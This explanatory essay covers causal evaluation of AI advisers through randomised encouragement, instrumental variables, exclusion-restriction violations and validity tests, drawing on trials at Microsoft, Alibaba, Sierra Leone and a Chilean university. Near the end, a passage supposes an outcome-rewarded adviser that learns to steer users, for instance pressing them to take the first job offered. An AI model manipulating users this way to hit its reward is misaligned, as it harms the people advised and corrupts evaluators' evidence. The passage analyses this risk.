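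Stronger encouragement also changes who the compliers are. Cui and colleagues suggest that some Accenture developers may have adopted Copilot to satisfy their managers, while the Microsoft developers, who were encouraged by email, may have been more likely to sign up because they expected to benefit. If so, the effect among compliers could be larger at Microsoft even if Copilot were equally useful at both companies.

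## Randomising the recommendation itself

Which action an experiment can study depends on whether it randomises access to an adviser, encouragement to use it, or the recommendation a user sees. Microsoft's emails changed who used Copilot, but not what it suggested. In the careers service's trial, every user had the adviser, and a coin toss determined only whether it recommended the course.

| What the evaluator randomises | Action it can serve as an instrument for | Example |
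|---|---|---|
| Access to the adviser | Using the adviser, or following its advice in general | Alibaba's assistant for customer-service agents |
| Encouragement to use the adviser | Using the adviser | Microsoft's emails about Copilot |
| The recommendation a user sees | Taking the recommended action | The careers service's coin toss |

Access to the careers adviser would be a poor instrument for taking the course, because the adviser might also help people improve their CVs and find vacancies, which would break the exclusion restriction. Randomising the recommendation avoids this problem, but it can't show whether having an adviser is worthwhile, because everyone in the trial has one.

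### Advice for, advice against and no advice

The careers service compared a recommendation to take the course with no recommendation, but advisers also recommend against options. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) sets out a framework that covers recommendations both for and against. In the November 2026 version of the paper, an adviser can recommend "yes", recommend "no" or make no recommendation on a yes-or-no decision. Each person has a potential decision in each of these three cases, which makes eight possible patterns, and McLaughlin and Spiess sort them into four response types.

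| Response type | Decision if advised "no" | Decision without a recommendation | Decision if advised "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No |
| Ignore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comply | No | No | Yes |
| Comply | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defy | Yes | No | No |
| Defy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change | No | Yes | No |

Their monotonicity assumption is that a recommendation can only move people towards what it recommends. If D is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

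D(advised "no") ≤ D(no recommendation) ≤ D(advised "yes")

This rules out the defy and change types. Each person's type then depends only on what she would do without a recommendation and whether she complies when she gets one.

The assumption can fail if the adviser follows a strange rule. If a hiring algorithm commented only on weak applicants, for example, a manager might treat any comment as a bad sign. She would then hire the applicants it didn't comment on and reject the others, even those it recommended hiring.

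"Comply" covers more people here than "complier" did in the careers service's trial. Someone who would enrol without advice, but not if advised against it, counted as an always-taker in that trial because the adviser never recommended against the course. Suppose 8 of the 20 always-takers in every 100 users are like this, and that the course raises their chance of a job by 25 percentage points while doing nothing for the other 12. A trial that randomly advised users for or against the course would change enrolment by 48 points instead of 40. It would estimate an effect of 12.5 points instead of 10 because it would also cover these 8 people, and each estimate would be correct for the group it covers.

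The same reasoning applies to choosing what to recommend. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the benefit of advising "yes" or "no" depends on the effect among people who would follow that advice but would otherwise have chosen the opposite. Developers usually target the average effect on everyone with the same features instead, which can favour a different recommendation.

### A hiring game with four sets of advice

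To test this, McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online game in which 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Players could win a bonus if a randomly chosen decision was right. They knew which job each applicant wanted. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. The algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Either piece of information, used well on its own, would give the right decision 76% of the time.

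The researchers randomly assigned players to one of four recommendation rules or to a control group without recommendations, and explained the rule to everyone assigned one.

| Rule | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | None | None | None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 76.2% |
| Complementary | No | Yes | Yes | No | 81.6% |
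| Triage | No | None | Yes | Yes | 78.8% |
| Complementary Triage | No | None | Yes | No | 80.1% |

The Predictive rule gives the most accurate recommendations possible from personality type alone. The Complementary rule differs only for type E. Most type E applicants were good hires, but only because the group included engineers, whom players would hire anyway. Most type E applicants who weren't engineers were bad hires, so the Complementary rule recommends against everyone of type E and relies on players to overrule it for engineers.

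A player who always followed the Predictive rule would have been right 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the Complementary rule. Players overruled the Complementary rule more often (25.6% of the time, against 19.7%), yet they made better decisions with it. Ranking the two rules by accuracy, or by how often players followed them, would therefore have favoured the Predictive rule, even though it led to worse decisions.

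Because the researchers randomised the rule, they could compare these results without assuming anything about response types. Predicting how an untested rule would perform is harder, since people may respond differently to the same recommendation when it comes from a different rule. For example, they may give little weight to a "yes" from an adviser that recommends everybody.

McLaughlin and Spiess describe a method that assumes players' responses to a recommendation do not depend on the whole rule. For each personality type, it picks the recommendation from whichever group of players made the most accurate decisions about that type. In the game, the method selected the Triage rule. The accuracy figures it picked must average at least 81.6%, the Complementary group's average, because that group's figures were among the candidates. But the players who used the Triage rule were right only 78.8%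 of the time. Some of this shortfall could be chance, since the method picks the highest of several noisy figures. It could also mean that players' responses did depend on the whole rule.

The game made overruling the algorithm unusually easy because players could see a chart of how job and personality related to quality. Even so, 376 of the 961 players who received recommendations got at least one question about their rule wrong. The results were clearer among players who got every question right.

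### Why an ordinary adviser supplies no instrument

A company usually uses a single rule to choose recommendations based on users' recorded features. Suppose the careers adviser recommends the course to every user without savings and to nobody else. Comparing users who saw the recommendation with users who didn't then means comparing people without savings to people with savings. Adjusting for savings doesn't help, because all users with the same savings status received the same advice.

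Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, describes this as a lack of overlap in recommendations. An ordinary adviser can still have the overlap in actions that weighting needs, because some users without savings will take the course and others won't. Zhou therefore splits the effect of a recommendation on people with given features into two parts:

effect of recommending = rise in take-up × effect of the action

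An evaluator can estimate the effect of the action by adjusting ordinary records, though unmeasured differences could bias the estimate, as in the dispute over the sepsis alert. Those records can't show how much the recommendation would raise take-up among users with savings, because these users have never seen it. Zhou suggests assuming that similar people respond similarly, or setting limits on the response, and then calculating the worst case. If the course raises job rates among users with savings by 10 percentage points, and recommending it would raise their take-up by between 0 and 30 points, recommending it to 100 of them would add between 0 and 3 jobs.

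Variation in recommendations that looks random often isn't. A manager may see two applicants who seem identical to her but receive different recommendations because the algorithm uses information she lacks. That information probably also predicts how good the applicants are, so the recommendation cannot serve as an instrument.

There are partial exceptions. If the adviser recommends the course to everyone whose predicted chance of work is below 50%, users at 49% and 51% are nearly alike but get different advice. An evaluator can compare them to estimate an effect for people near the cut-off, but not for anyone else. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two people who type the same thing may get different recommendations. But people rarely have identical conversations, and an evaluator would need to know how likely each recommendation was in each conversation.

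Randomising recommendations gives every kind of user some chance of receiving each one. The evaluator can then estimate the effect on compliers separately for users with and without savings, without assuming that people's choices are as good as random.

Randomising the recommendation gives some users worse advice. The service can reduce this harm by sometimes withholding a recommendation instead of reversing it, or by randomising only when the adviser predicts that the two choices will turn out almost equally well. In the second case, the estimate covers only those close decisions. Randomising for fewer people also makes the estimate less precise. If the service withholds its recommendation from 10% of users instead of 50%, it needs about 2.8 times as many users for an equally precise estimate. At 2%, it needs about 13 times as many.

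### When users have no reason to comply

Users may also be less willing to follow an adviser if they know that some of its recommendations are random. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) models this problem mathematically. Users arrive one at a time, each with her own belief about whether an action helps. Each user takes the action if she expects it to help after seeing the recommendation.

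If the adviser starts with no evidence, its recommendation gives people no reason to change their minds. Everyone is then an always-taker or a never-taker, so a random recommendation doesn't change what anybody does and cannot serve as an instrument.

Ngo and colleagues propose starting with a period without recommendations, in which the adviser records outcomes for people who choose the action and people who don't. The gap between the two groups' outcomes includes selection bias, but a sceptic may accept that selection alone could not explain a sufficiently large gap. If the gap passes a high threshold, the adviser then recommends the action to everyone. Otherwise, it recommends the action to a small random share of users and advises the rest against it.

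A sceptic who gets a recommendation to act can't tell whether it reflects strong evidence or chance. She will comply if the random recommendations are rare enough. Let m be how harmful she expects the action to be on average, on a scale where effects run from −1 to 1, and let q be the probability she gives to the evidence passing the threshold. The model guarantees that she will comply if

random share ≤ q / (q + 4m)

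If m and q are both 0.1, the adviser can send random recommendations to up to 20% of users. If m stays at 0.1 but q is 0.01, the limit falls to about 2.4%. The adviser can therefore randomise least among the people who most need persuading, so the estimate improves slowly.

Once the adviser has a rough estimate, it can alternate between recommending for and against the action until it is clear which is better, then recommend that choice to every later user. More users comply as the estimate improves, because they think the adviser is more likely to know already which choice is better.

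Ngo and colleagues support these results with proofs and computer simulations, not with experiments on people. The users in their model know the adviser's policy and update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The model also assumes that the action has the same effect on everyone. If effects differ, the estimated effect could change during a trial as compliance grows, because the first compliers would be people who needed little persuading and stronger sceptics would join them later. This could happen even if the action's effect on each person stayed the same.

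### Allocating medicines in Sierra Leone

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* reports that Sierra Leone's government faced little resistance when it randomised access to an AI adviser. The country provides free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but health facilities did not receive about 42% of what they requested. Until 2023, officials mainly used a spreadsheet that estimated each facility's needs from its average use over the previous three months. The new system forecasts demand with machine learning and recommends quantities of 36 products for each facility.

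In the second quarter of 2023, the government introduced the system in 5 of 16 districts, chosen at random. National planners and district pharmacists could override its recommendations but seldom did. The overlap between recommended and actual allocations ranged from 89% to 100% across districts. The researchers attribute the lower figures mainly to logistical and communication problems.

The table gives the main results, with coefficients in standard deviations of consumption.

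| Estimate | Coefficient (standard error) | Reported increase in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of introducing the system | 0.116 (0.046) | 19% |
| Effect among compliers | 0.115 (0.038) | 37% |

Compliance was almost complete, so the system's effect where people followed it should be similar to its overall effect, even though the second percentage seems to show that it was twice as large. Dividing 19% by the 0.887 rise in compliance gives only 21%.

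The 19% and 37% differ because the researchers converted the coefficients into percentages in different ways. For the 19%, they divided the coefficient by the estimated average consumption score without the system. For the 37%, they multiplied the coefficient by each product's standard deviation, divided by that product's average consumption, and averaged the results across products. Applying this second method to the published figures for the 36 products reproduces the 37%, and it also converts the 0.116 coefficient for introducing the system into 37%. So the larger percentage is not evidence of a larger effect among compliers.

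The second method gives every product equal weight, so products with low and erratic consumption raise the average. It implies an increase of 12% for one type of paracetamol tablet but 112% for povidone iodine, an antiseptic. The 19% is also hard to interpret, because a consumption score of zero in the paper's formula means average consumption rather than no consumption. A percentage of the average score is therefore not a percentage of the medicines people received.

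The paper also calls the 37% both an increase in consumption and a reduction in unmet demand, which are different quantities. If patients received 58 of every 100 units they needed, a 37% increase would bring them to about 79 and cut unmet demand by half.

The small number of districts makes the result less certain than the sample of 1,058 facilities suggests. Facilities in the same district share managers, roads and disease outbreaks, so a late delivery or a bad malaria season in one or two districts could noticeably change the result. The researchers appear to have calculated the standard error for the main estimate as if the facilities were independent, which probably makes it too small.

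To make the groups more comparable, they weighted facilities in the other 11 districts so that their earlier trends matched those in the 5 districts with the system. A simpler comparison of changes over time gave an increase of 21%. Another check, which compared products the system allocated with those it did not and included data from the later nationwide rollout, gave 18%. This makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to the first 5 districts.

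The trial also can't show which of the system's recommendations helped. The system based each facility's recommendation on that facility's data, so the missing-variation problem remains within the districts that used the system.

Before the launch, the researchers also held two training sessions for policymakers and frontline workers in those districts. Trained staff might have kept better records or delivered stock more promptly, which could have raised recorded consumption even if the new allocations were no better than the old ones. A government deciding whether to introduce the system and the training together would count any such gain as part of the benefit, but it would violate the exclusion restriction behind the estimate among compliers. The researchers consider the restriction highly plausible because patients and facility staff did not know about the new system. That argument is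 weaker if the frontline workers who attended the training included facility staff.

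## When encouragement changes outcomes by other routes

Encouragement often has side effects, as the training sessions in Sierra Leone may have had. A message recommending a course may prompt a user to apply for more jobs, and an email about a study chatbot may remind a student that an exam is close. The intention-to-treat effect rightly includes these side effects, but dividing it by the change in take-up counts them as effects of the action.

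### Why a coin toss is not enough

Let Y(z, d) be the outcome a person would have with assignment z and action d. The exclusion restriction requires that, for every person,

Y(1, d) = Y(0, d) for both d = 0 and d = 1

Whether Amira takes the course or skips it, the adviser's recommendation must not itself change her outcome. A coin toss makes the advised and unadvised groups alike before the message goes out, but it doesn't stop the message from affecting people in other ways afterwards.

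*Instrumental Variables* (2014), a review of the method, notes that a trial's design rarely guarantees the exclusion restriction. The exception is a double-blind placebo trial of a single dose, in which neither patients nor doctors know who got the drug. Nobody can test advice that way, because users have to read a recommendation before they can follow it.

The review discusses an experiment in which researchers sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, reminding them that flu season was coming and encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. The letters raised vaccination by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospitalisation by 1.5 points. The usual estimate, which divides the second effect by the first, implies that vaccination cut compliers' risk of hospitalisation by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 9.

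The review assesses the restriction separately for always-takers and never-takers. Always-takers, who would get the vaccine with or without the letter, are probably at high risk, and the letter may have led their doctors to suggest other precautions too. Never-takers, who would not get it either way, are probably at low risk, so their doctors had little reason to do anything else. If other precautions had kept one patient in every 100 out of hospital, they would account for 8.4 of the 12.5 points.

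*Canonical Research Designs IV* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2023) points out that the Vietnam draft lottery has a similar weakness. Some men whose numbers put them at risk of the draft may have stayed in school or fled to Canada to avoid it. Either choice could have affected the rest of their lives, even though they never served.

### How low take-up magnifies a direct effect

Suppose the careers service's message raises every user's chance of finding work by h, whether or not the user takes the course. The average outcome in the advised group rises by h, so the difference between the groups is no longer c × LATE but c × LATE + h. Dividing by c, the share of compliers, gives

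estimate = LATE + h / c

In the careers service's trial, the course adds 10 points to compliers' job rate and the recommendation raises enrolment by 40 points. If the message itself also raises the job rate by 3 points for everyone, the estimate rises to 17.5 points. The table shows the estimate for the same 3-point effect at other levels of take-up.

| Rise in take-up | Extra jobs from the course, per 100 users | Extra jobs from the message, per 100 users | Estimated effect of the course |
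|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 10 | 3 | 13 points |
| 40 points | 4 | 3 | 17.5 points |
| 10 points | 1 | 3 | 40 points |

With a 10-point rise in take-up, the message adds 30 points to the estimate, three times the true effect of the course. A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval but leave this error in place. In Microsoft's Copilot trial, 8.5% of invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. If the invitation itself had made all invited developers 1% more productive, it would have added about 12 percentage points to the estimated effect of Copilot over that period.

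The message does not have to affect everyone. Goldsmith-Pinkham gives a more general formula, from Angrist, Imbens and Rubin's 1996 article, in which always-takers and never-takers contribute a bias of

average direct effect on non-compliers × (share of non-compliers / share of compliers)

If only the careers service's non-compliers, 60 in every 100 users, gain the 3 points, the bias is 3 × 60/40 = 4.5 points. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) reports a simulation in which 85% of people were non-compliers and assignment improved their outcomes by 0.20 standard deviations. By the same formula, the bias is 0.20 × 85/15, or about 1.1 standard deviations, which is more than twice the 0.50 by which assignment improved compliers' outcomes. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) derives a similar result for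 regression estimates, where the bias from a direct effect also depends on how strongly the instrument shifts the action.

Direct effects can also make an action look less useful than it is. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, considers a randomly assigned subsidy for college tuition. Students who would have gone to college anyway have more money, so they may work less later. In Jones's worked example, the subsidy lowers these students' earnings by about 5%, and there are twice as many of them as compliers. An estimated return to college of 22% would then be 10 points too low. A free subscription to an AI adviser could have a similar effect on freelancers who would otherwise have paid for it.

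### Two trials of a course assistant in Chile

Sebastian Gallegos, an economist at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, built a chatbot for the university's econometrics course from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets and exams. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials of the chatbot with about 300 students.

Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students received three emails that introduced the assistant and encouraged them to use it. The others got no emails but could find the assistant on the course website. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and sent about half of them three emails on how to use the assistant. These emails included prompts for students to copy, which told the assistant to act as a tutor, withhold final answers, set practice questions and check its own work.

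| Effect of being sent the emails | Encouragement, midterm exam | Guidance, final exam |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about the assistant | +21 points | Not reported |
| Had seen the guidance | Not applicable | +58 points |
| Used the assistant at least once | +11 points | +11 points |
| Number of uses per student | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Exam grade, in standard deviations (standard error) | 0.05 (0.12) | 0.22 (0.10) |

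The encouragement emails had no clear effect on grades. Gallegos also uses the emails as an instrument to estimate the effects of knowing about the assistant (0.25 standard deviations), using it at least once (0.48) and each additional use (0.04). None of these estimates can be distinguished from zero, and all of them are the same small difference in grades divided by different numbers. They also require different assumptions. The 0.25 estimate is valid only if the emails had no effect on students who already knew about the assistant, who made up two-thirds of the control group. The 0.48 estimate is valid only if the emails had no effect on students who would have used it anyway.

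For the guidance trial, Gallegos divides by the change in exposure to the guidance, which gives an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The paper does not divide by the change in use, but doing so with the published figures (0.218 / 0.109) gives 2.0 standard deviations. If new users accounted for the whole gain, using the assistant at least once would have moved a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 98th percentile. That is hard to believe, especially since the encouragement emails raised use by the same amount and barely changed grades. The guidance probably helped students who would have used the assistant anyway, by changing how they used it.

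The students' answers offer some support for this. The share who gave the highest rating for using the assistant like a tutor rose by 12 points, from 34%. On the final exam, the business students' gains came from questions that required written reasoning, while their multiple-choice scores hardly changed. But in the control group, 62% of students gave one of the two highest ratings for tutor-style use, although only 49% said they had used the assistant at all. Some of them must have been describing another tool, or how they thought they would use this one.

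*Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, Gallegos's summary for J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, concludes that giving students access to AI may not be enough without guidance. The trials provide only modest evidence for this conclusion. By a rough calculation, the two effects on grades differ by 0.17 standard deviations with a standard error of about 0.15, so chance could explain the difference. The two exams also covered different material, and students had more at stake in the final.

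### What else the emails could have done

The emails might have changed how students studied even if nobody had opened the assistant. On the morning of the midterm, an email reminded students that the exam was at 6 p.m. Another email gave a sample question with the assistant's answer, which explained what the constant in a simple regression means. A student who read it learned some econometrics without opening the assistant.

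The guidance emails may have been more useful in this way. The course's coordinators sent them, starting two days before the final, with prompts on particular topics, including probit and logit models. Students could reasonably have taken these as hints about what to revise. They could also have pasted the prompts into ordinary ChatGPT, since 95% of the control group already used some general AI tool to study. Gallegos acknowledges that the emails may have influenced study habits directly, and interprets the 0.39 as the effect of the whole guidance package.

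Reminders could matter in the same way in a trial at Columbia Business School, which Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*. The researchers gave each of 759 MBA students access to a voice chatbot before two randomly chosen class sessions out of ten. The student took a position on that class's business case, and the chatbot argued the opposite. Students also received email reminders before their assigned sessions, and these reminders may have led some to read the case more carefully, whether or not they talked to the chatbot for long.

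**Existing users may use the tool more.** In Gallegos's first trial, the emails added about 1.2 uses per student but only 11 new users per 100 students. If new users accounted for all the extra uses, they would have averaged about 11 uses each, compared with 3.5 among users in the control group. Both figures are imprecise, but some existing users probably used the assistant more too. A yes-or-no measure of use would count them as always-takers whose behaviour did not change, and would attribute any benefit they got from the extra use to the new users.

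*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a similar pattern across workplaces in a Danish survey of 25,000 workers from late 2024. Where employers had done nothing to promote AI chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work and 7% used them daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, the figures were 93% and 28%. Daily users therefore made up about 30% of those who had ever used a chatbot in workplaces that promoted them, compared with 18% in those that did not. Nobody randomised these policies, and workers who were keener on chatbots may have chosen employers who promoted them. But if encouragement has anything like this effect, it changes how often people use chatbots as well as whether they ever do, and a measure of "ever used a chatbot" misses the change in frequency.

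**The definition of use may leave out people who benefited.** Wang and colleagues counted students as chatbot users only if their conversation lasted at least ten minutes. In each session, more than 92% of the assigned students they tracked talked with the chatbot, but only 38–67% reached ten minutes. A student who argued with it for eight minutes therefore counted as a non-user, and anything she gained would inflate the estimated effect of longer conversations.

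The researchers also tried shorter cut-offs. Being assigned to the chatbot a second time raised voluntary contributions by 0.11 per later class session. The estimated effect of a second use on later sessions ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 contributions, depending on the cut-off, with the ten-minute rule giving 0.23. A higher cut-off counts fewer of the same students as users, so the calculation divides the same effect of assignment by a smaller number. The effect was statistically significant at every cut-off, so the choice of cut-off mainly affects the estimated size of the benefit rather than the evidence that there was one.

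At Alibaba, a customer-service agent counted as using the AI assistant in a chat only if the agent sent its text, with or without edits, so an agent who read the assistant's diagnosis and typed the same idea in other words did not count. Ni and colleagues recognise that access could affect agents who do not use the suggestions, but think the risk is small because the suggestions appeared in a separate box and left the normal workflow unchanged. Agents could still read the suggestions in that box without sending them, however. Access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points, and the researchers estimate that using the assistant in every chat would raise them by 0.184. If reading without sending accounted for 0.01 of the 0.042, it would account for about 0.044 of the 0.184.

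Errors in recording AI use can also make the estimate too small. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 84% of the people offered an AI assistant used it. The researchers took snapshots of the control group's answers every minute to check for secret AI use, and found signs of it for 13% of participants. If all of them had used AI, the offer raised AI use by 71 percentage points instead of 84, and the correct estimate of the effect of using AI would be 18% larger than one that ignored the control group's use.

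**People may drop another source of help.** Students who received Gallegos's guidance emails rated the course readings and lab sessions as less useful than the control group did, and may have relied on them less. If a student skips the readings because she is using the assistant, that is part of the assistant's effect and does not violate the restriction. The message violates the restriction if it makes people give up other help without taking the action. For example, a user of the careers service might see the recommendation, cancel an appointment with a human counsellor because she intends to take the course, and then never enrol. The lost appointment would make the course look less effective than it is.

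**Encouragement may change what people report.** Gallegos's assistant did not record who used it, so the figures on use come from surveys. Students who received several emails from the course staff might have been more likely to remember using it, or to say they had. If 3 of the 11 points in the first trial came from a change in reporting, the true rise in use was 8 points, and the estimated effect of use should be about 0.66 standard deviations instead of 0.48.

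If the outcome is also self-reported, encouragement can bias the numerator of the ratio too. In the Columbia trial, teaching assistants who did not know the assignments counted how often students spoke. But students rated their own comfort with speaking up, and they knew when they had been assigned to the chatbot. In the British chatbot trial, the numerator and denominator would both rely on self-reports, and the conversation itself could also affect well-being.

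**Advice may affect people who reject it.** Jones gives the example of a law that requires teenagers to stay in school. Those who drop out anyway may spend time and effort avoiding punishment, so the law affects them without adding to their education. An employee who dislikes the company's AI assistant might waste time pretending to use it. In the careers service's trial, recommending a course could change a never-taker's chances of finding work even though she doesn't enrol. She may lose confidence and apply for fewer jobs, or she may resent the suggestion and try harder to find work without the course.

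### When advice reaches the comparison group

Encouragement can also affect people who never received it, which statisticians call interference. This is separate from the exclusion restriction, which concerns how a person's own assignment affects their outcome. Even if a message affects its recipients only by getting them to take the course, it could still cause interference if users talk to each other or compete for the same jobs.

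In the first trial, Gallegos sent the emails to only a third of the students, partly because he expected them to talk to each other and wanted to limit how far the information would spread. In the second trial, 17% of the control group said that someone had shared the guidance with them. Another 17% said they had received the emails themselves, although the university had not sent them any. They may have seen a forwarded copy or confused the emails with others from the course.

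Suppose advised users of the careers service tell their friends about the course, and 10% of unadvised users enrol as a result. If the course helps them as much as it helps other compliers, the job rate in the unadvised group rises from 48% to 49%. The difference in job rates between the groups falls from 4 points to 3, which understates what the service would gain by advising everyone instead of no one. But the difference in enrolment also falls, from 40 points to 30, so the estimated effect of the course is still 3/0.3, or 10 points. If the friends also pass on interview tips that add another point to the unadvised group's job rate, the difference in job rates falls to 2 points and the estimate falls to 2/0.3, or 6.7 points.

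Gallegos makes a similar correction by counting control students as exposed if they had seen the guidance, wherever they got it. This works best if second-hand guidance is as good as the original, but a student who hears about one prompt from a friend has received less than a student who got three emails. Whether a control student sees the guidance also depends on which of her friends received it, so she could be exposed under one random assignment and not under another. Gallegos therefore presents the estimates as effects of emailing some students in a class where information spreads, rather than of guidance on isolated individuals.

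Competition has the opposite effect from sharing. Suppose advising 100 users leads 40 more of them to enrol and four more to find work, but two of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people in the unadvised group. The job rates are then 52% and 46%, and the estimated effect of the course is 6/0.4, or 15 points. The true net gain is two jobs per 40 extra enrolments, or 5 points.

The Columbia results could include some competition of this kind. Each section had more than 70 students and limited class time, so a student who spoke more often may have left less time for the others. The 31% increase in Wang and colleagues' abstract is a difference between students, so it doesn't show that the class as a whole had more discussion.

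In workplaces, AI use can change the jobs of people who do not use it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that even workers who had never used a chatbot reported new tasks created by chatbots. New AI-related tasks in their survey included checking AI output and writing policies on its use. If a company gave an assistant to a random half of a team and the other half, the control group, had to check its output, the control group would get less of its own work done and the comparison would overstate how much the assistant raised productivity.

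### An adviser that works by persuasion

An outcome-steering adviser is much more likely to violate the exclusion restriction than a plain notice that a course exists, which may have little effect on people who ignore it. If developers reward the adviser when users find work, or when its forecasts come true, the reward is the same whether the course or something else produced the result. Training could then favour any wording that changes outcomes, including the outcomes of always-takers and never-takers, who make up 60 of every 100 users in the careers service's trial.

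Suppose the adviser recommends a course and adds a forecast, "You will find work within six months." A never-taker might skip the course but find the forecast encouraging and send off more applications. Another might feel the deadline approaching and accept a worse job than she otherwise would have. Both outcomes match the forecast, and the adviser influenced both, although neither user took the course.

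A trial of this adviser could make a useless course look effective. If the course does nothing but the message itself raises everyone's job rate by 4 points, the estimated effect of the course is 4/0.4, or 10 points. The estimate would be the same if the course raised the job rate of those who took it by 10 points and the message had no effect of its own. If the adviser then becomes more persuasive and the message adds 6 points, the estimate rises to 15, though the course is the same.

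More persuasive advice may also increase take-up, which on its own would reduce the bias. But Jones points out that a tuition subsidy large enough to create many compliers also tends to have a larger direct effect on everyone else. If a new version of the adviser raises enrolment by 60 points instead of 40, but its direct effect grows from 3 points to 6, the bias increases from 7.5 points to 10.

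An adviser that adapts to each user could make the problem worse. Once it has learned that someone will never enrol, recommending the course achieves nothing, so it would do better to change her outcome in another way, such as by giving her a useful list of vacancies or pressing her to take the first job she is offered. The adviser's direct effects would then be largest among never-takers, whose outcomes the calculation assumes the recommendation cannot change.

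## Testing, bounding and designing around those other routes

Data can sometimes refute the exclusion restriction but can never confirm it, because the restriction concerns outcomes that nobody observes. The careers service, for example, cannot see how an advised user who took the course would have fared if she had taken it without the recommendation. An evaluator can still check some things that must be true if the instrument is valid, and failing any of these checks reveals a problem with the trial.

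### People whom encouragement cannot move

If a message works only through the course, it should make no difference to people whose enrolment it cannot change. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, call this check the zero-first-stage test, because economists call an instrument's effect on take-up the "first stage". One of their examples is research that used being Catholic as an instrument for attending a Catholic high school in the United States. Almost no pupils who were in public schools at about age 13 went on to a Catholic high school. Among these pupils, Catholics still had better school results, so being Catholic must have been linked to results in some other way.

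Ni and colleagues ran a version of this test at Alibaba, using the agents who had access to the AI assistant but never used it. They found no statistically significant effects of access on these agents and took this as support for the exclusion restriction. The result is reassuring for speed but not for customers' ratings. Access cut the time needed to identify a problem by 8.2% overall, and the interval for agents who never used the assistant runs from about 3% faster to 5% slower. The estimated effect on these agents' ratings was 0.039 points, almost the same as the 0.042 for everyone with access. With a standard error of 0.030, that estimate is consistent with no direct effect or with one that explains the whole gain.

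The never-users also selected themselves after the trial began, and the control group has no matching set of people who turned the assistant down. Agents with higher earlier ratings used it less. If luck had raised some of those ratings, they would tend to fall later, which could hide a direct benefit. In the Medicare trial, by contrast, control members also showed whether they would log in.

It is safer to pick the group before the coin toss, based on something that makes the action impossible. For example, the careers service could pick users in towns where the course is full. But a recommendation they cannot act on may irritate them, so its direct effect may be different for them than for everyone else.

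### Groups that cannot have fewer than zero members

Another test needs only the trial's main results. Suppose a different careers service runs the same kind of trial and gets these figures.

| Outcome, per 100 users | Advised | Not advised | Implied number of compliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course, found work | 14 | 8 | 14 − 8 = 6 |
| Took the course, no work | 6 | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Skipped the course, found work | 32 | 29 | 29 − 32 = −3 |
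| Skipped the course, no work | 48 | 61 | 61 − 48 = 13 |

If the instrument is valid, the subtraction that isolated compliers in the original trial also works here, and it gives 6 compliers who find work with the course. For people who skipped the course, the subtraction is done in the opposite order. The third row then implies that −3 compliers would find work without the course, which is impossible.

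In this invented example, 80 of every 100 users are never-takers, and the message itself raises their job rate from 30% to 40%. The course adds 10 points to the job rate of the 10 compliers, but the usual calculation puts its effect at (46 − 37)/0.1, or 90 points.

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived these conditions in 1997. For an outcome such as earnings, the conditions must hold for every possible range of earnings. Kitagawa's *A Test for Instrument Validity* (2015) develops a statistical test of whether any violation is larger than chance would produce. Huber and Mellace's *Testing instrument validity for LATE identification based on inequality moment constraints* uses averages instead. In the table, 90 unadvised users skipped the course and 29 of them found work. About 80 of the 90 should be never-takers, so at most 29/80, or 36%, of never-takers would find work without the message.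 But 40% of the advised users who declined, all of them never-takers, found work.

A failure does not show which assumption is wrong. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) gives the weaker condition that applies if there may be defiers, and the figures in the table satisfy it. The exclusion restriction could therefore hold if at least 3 in every 100 users were defiers. Huber and Mellace note that there can be no defiers in a randomised trial where only assigned people can act, so a failure there suggests that the exclusion restriction is wrong.

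The test can miss a large bias. If the message had raised never-takers' job rate by 5 points instead of 10, every number in the last column would be positive, and the estimated effect of the course would still be 50 points, five times the true effect. The test is even weaker when encouragement changes many people's take-up. In the original careers trial, with 40 compliers per 100 users, the message could have raised never-takers' job rate from 30% to 80% without the test detecting it. Słoczyński and colleagues, who warn that a pass is especially uninformative in such cases, found no evidence against the Oregon Medicaid lottery as an instrument but clearly rejected a well-known one from Philadelphia, assignment to the most lenient bail judge. Defiers are a likely reason for that rejection, as with officials who screen the same applicants differently.

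### When two encouragements disagree

A service that has tried two encouragements can compare the estimates from each. Suppose an email raises enrolment in a course by 20 percentage points and employment by 2, while a phone call raises them by 40 and 6. The estimated effect of the course on employment is 10 points using the email and 15 using the call.

The call may have a direct effect of 2 points, or both estimates may be right because the call persuades people the email does not. If everyone who responds to the email would also respond to the call, the call adds 20 compliers and four jobs per 100 users, so those extra compliers would have to gain 20 points each. That could happen if the people hardest to persuade have the most to gain. *Testing for Essential Heterogeneity in the Marginal Treatment Effects Model* (2026) develops a test for a related pattern, in which people choose an action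 partly because of how much they would gain from it.

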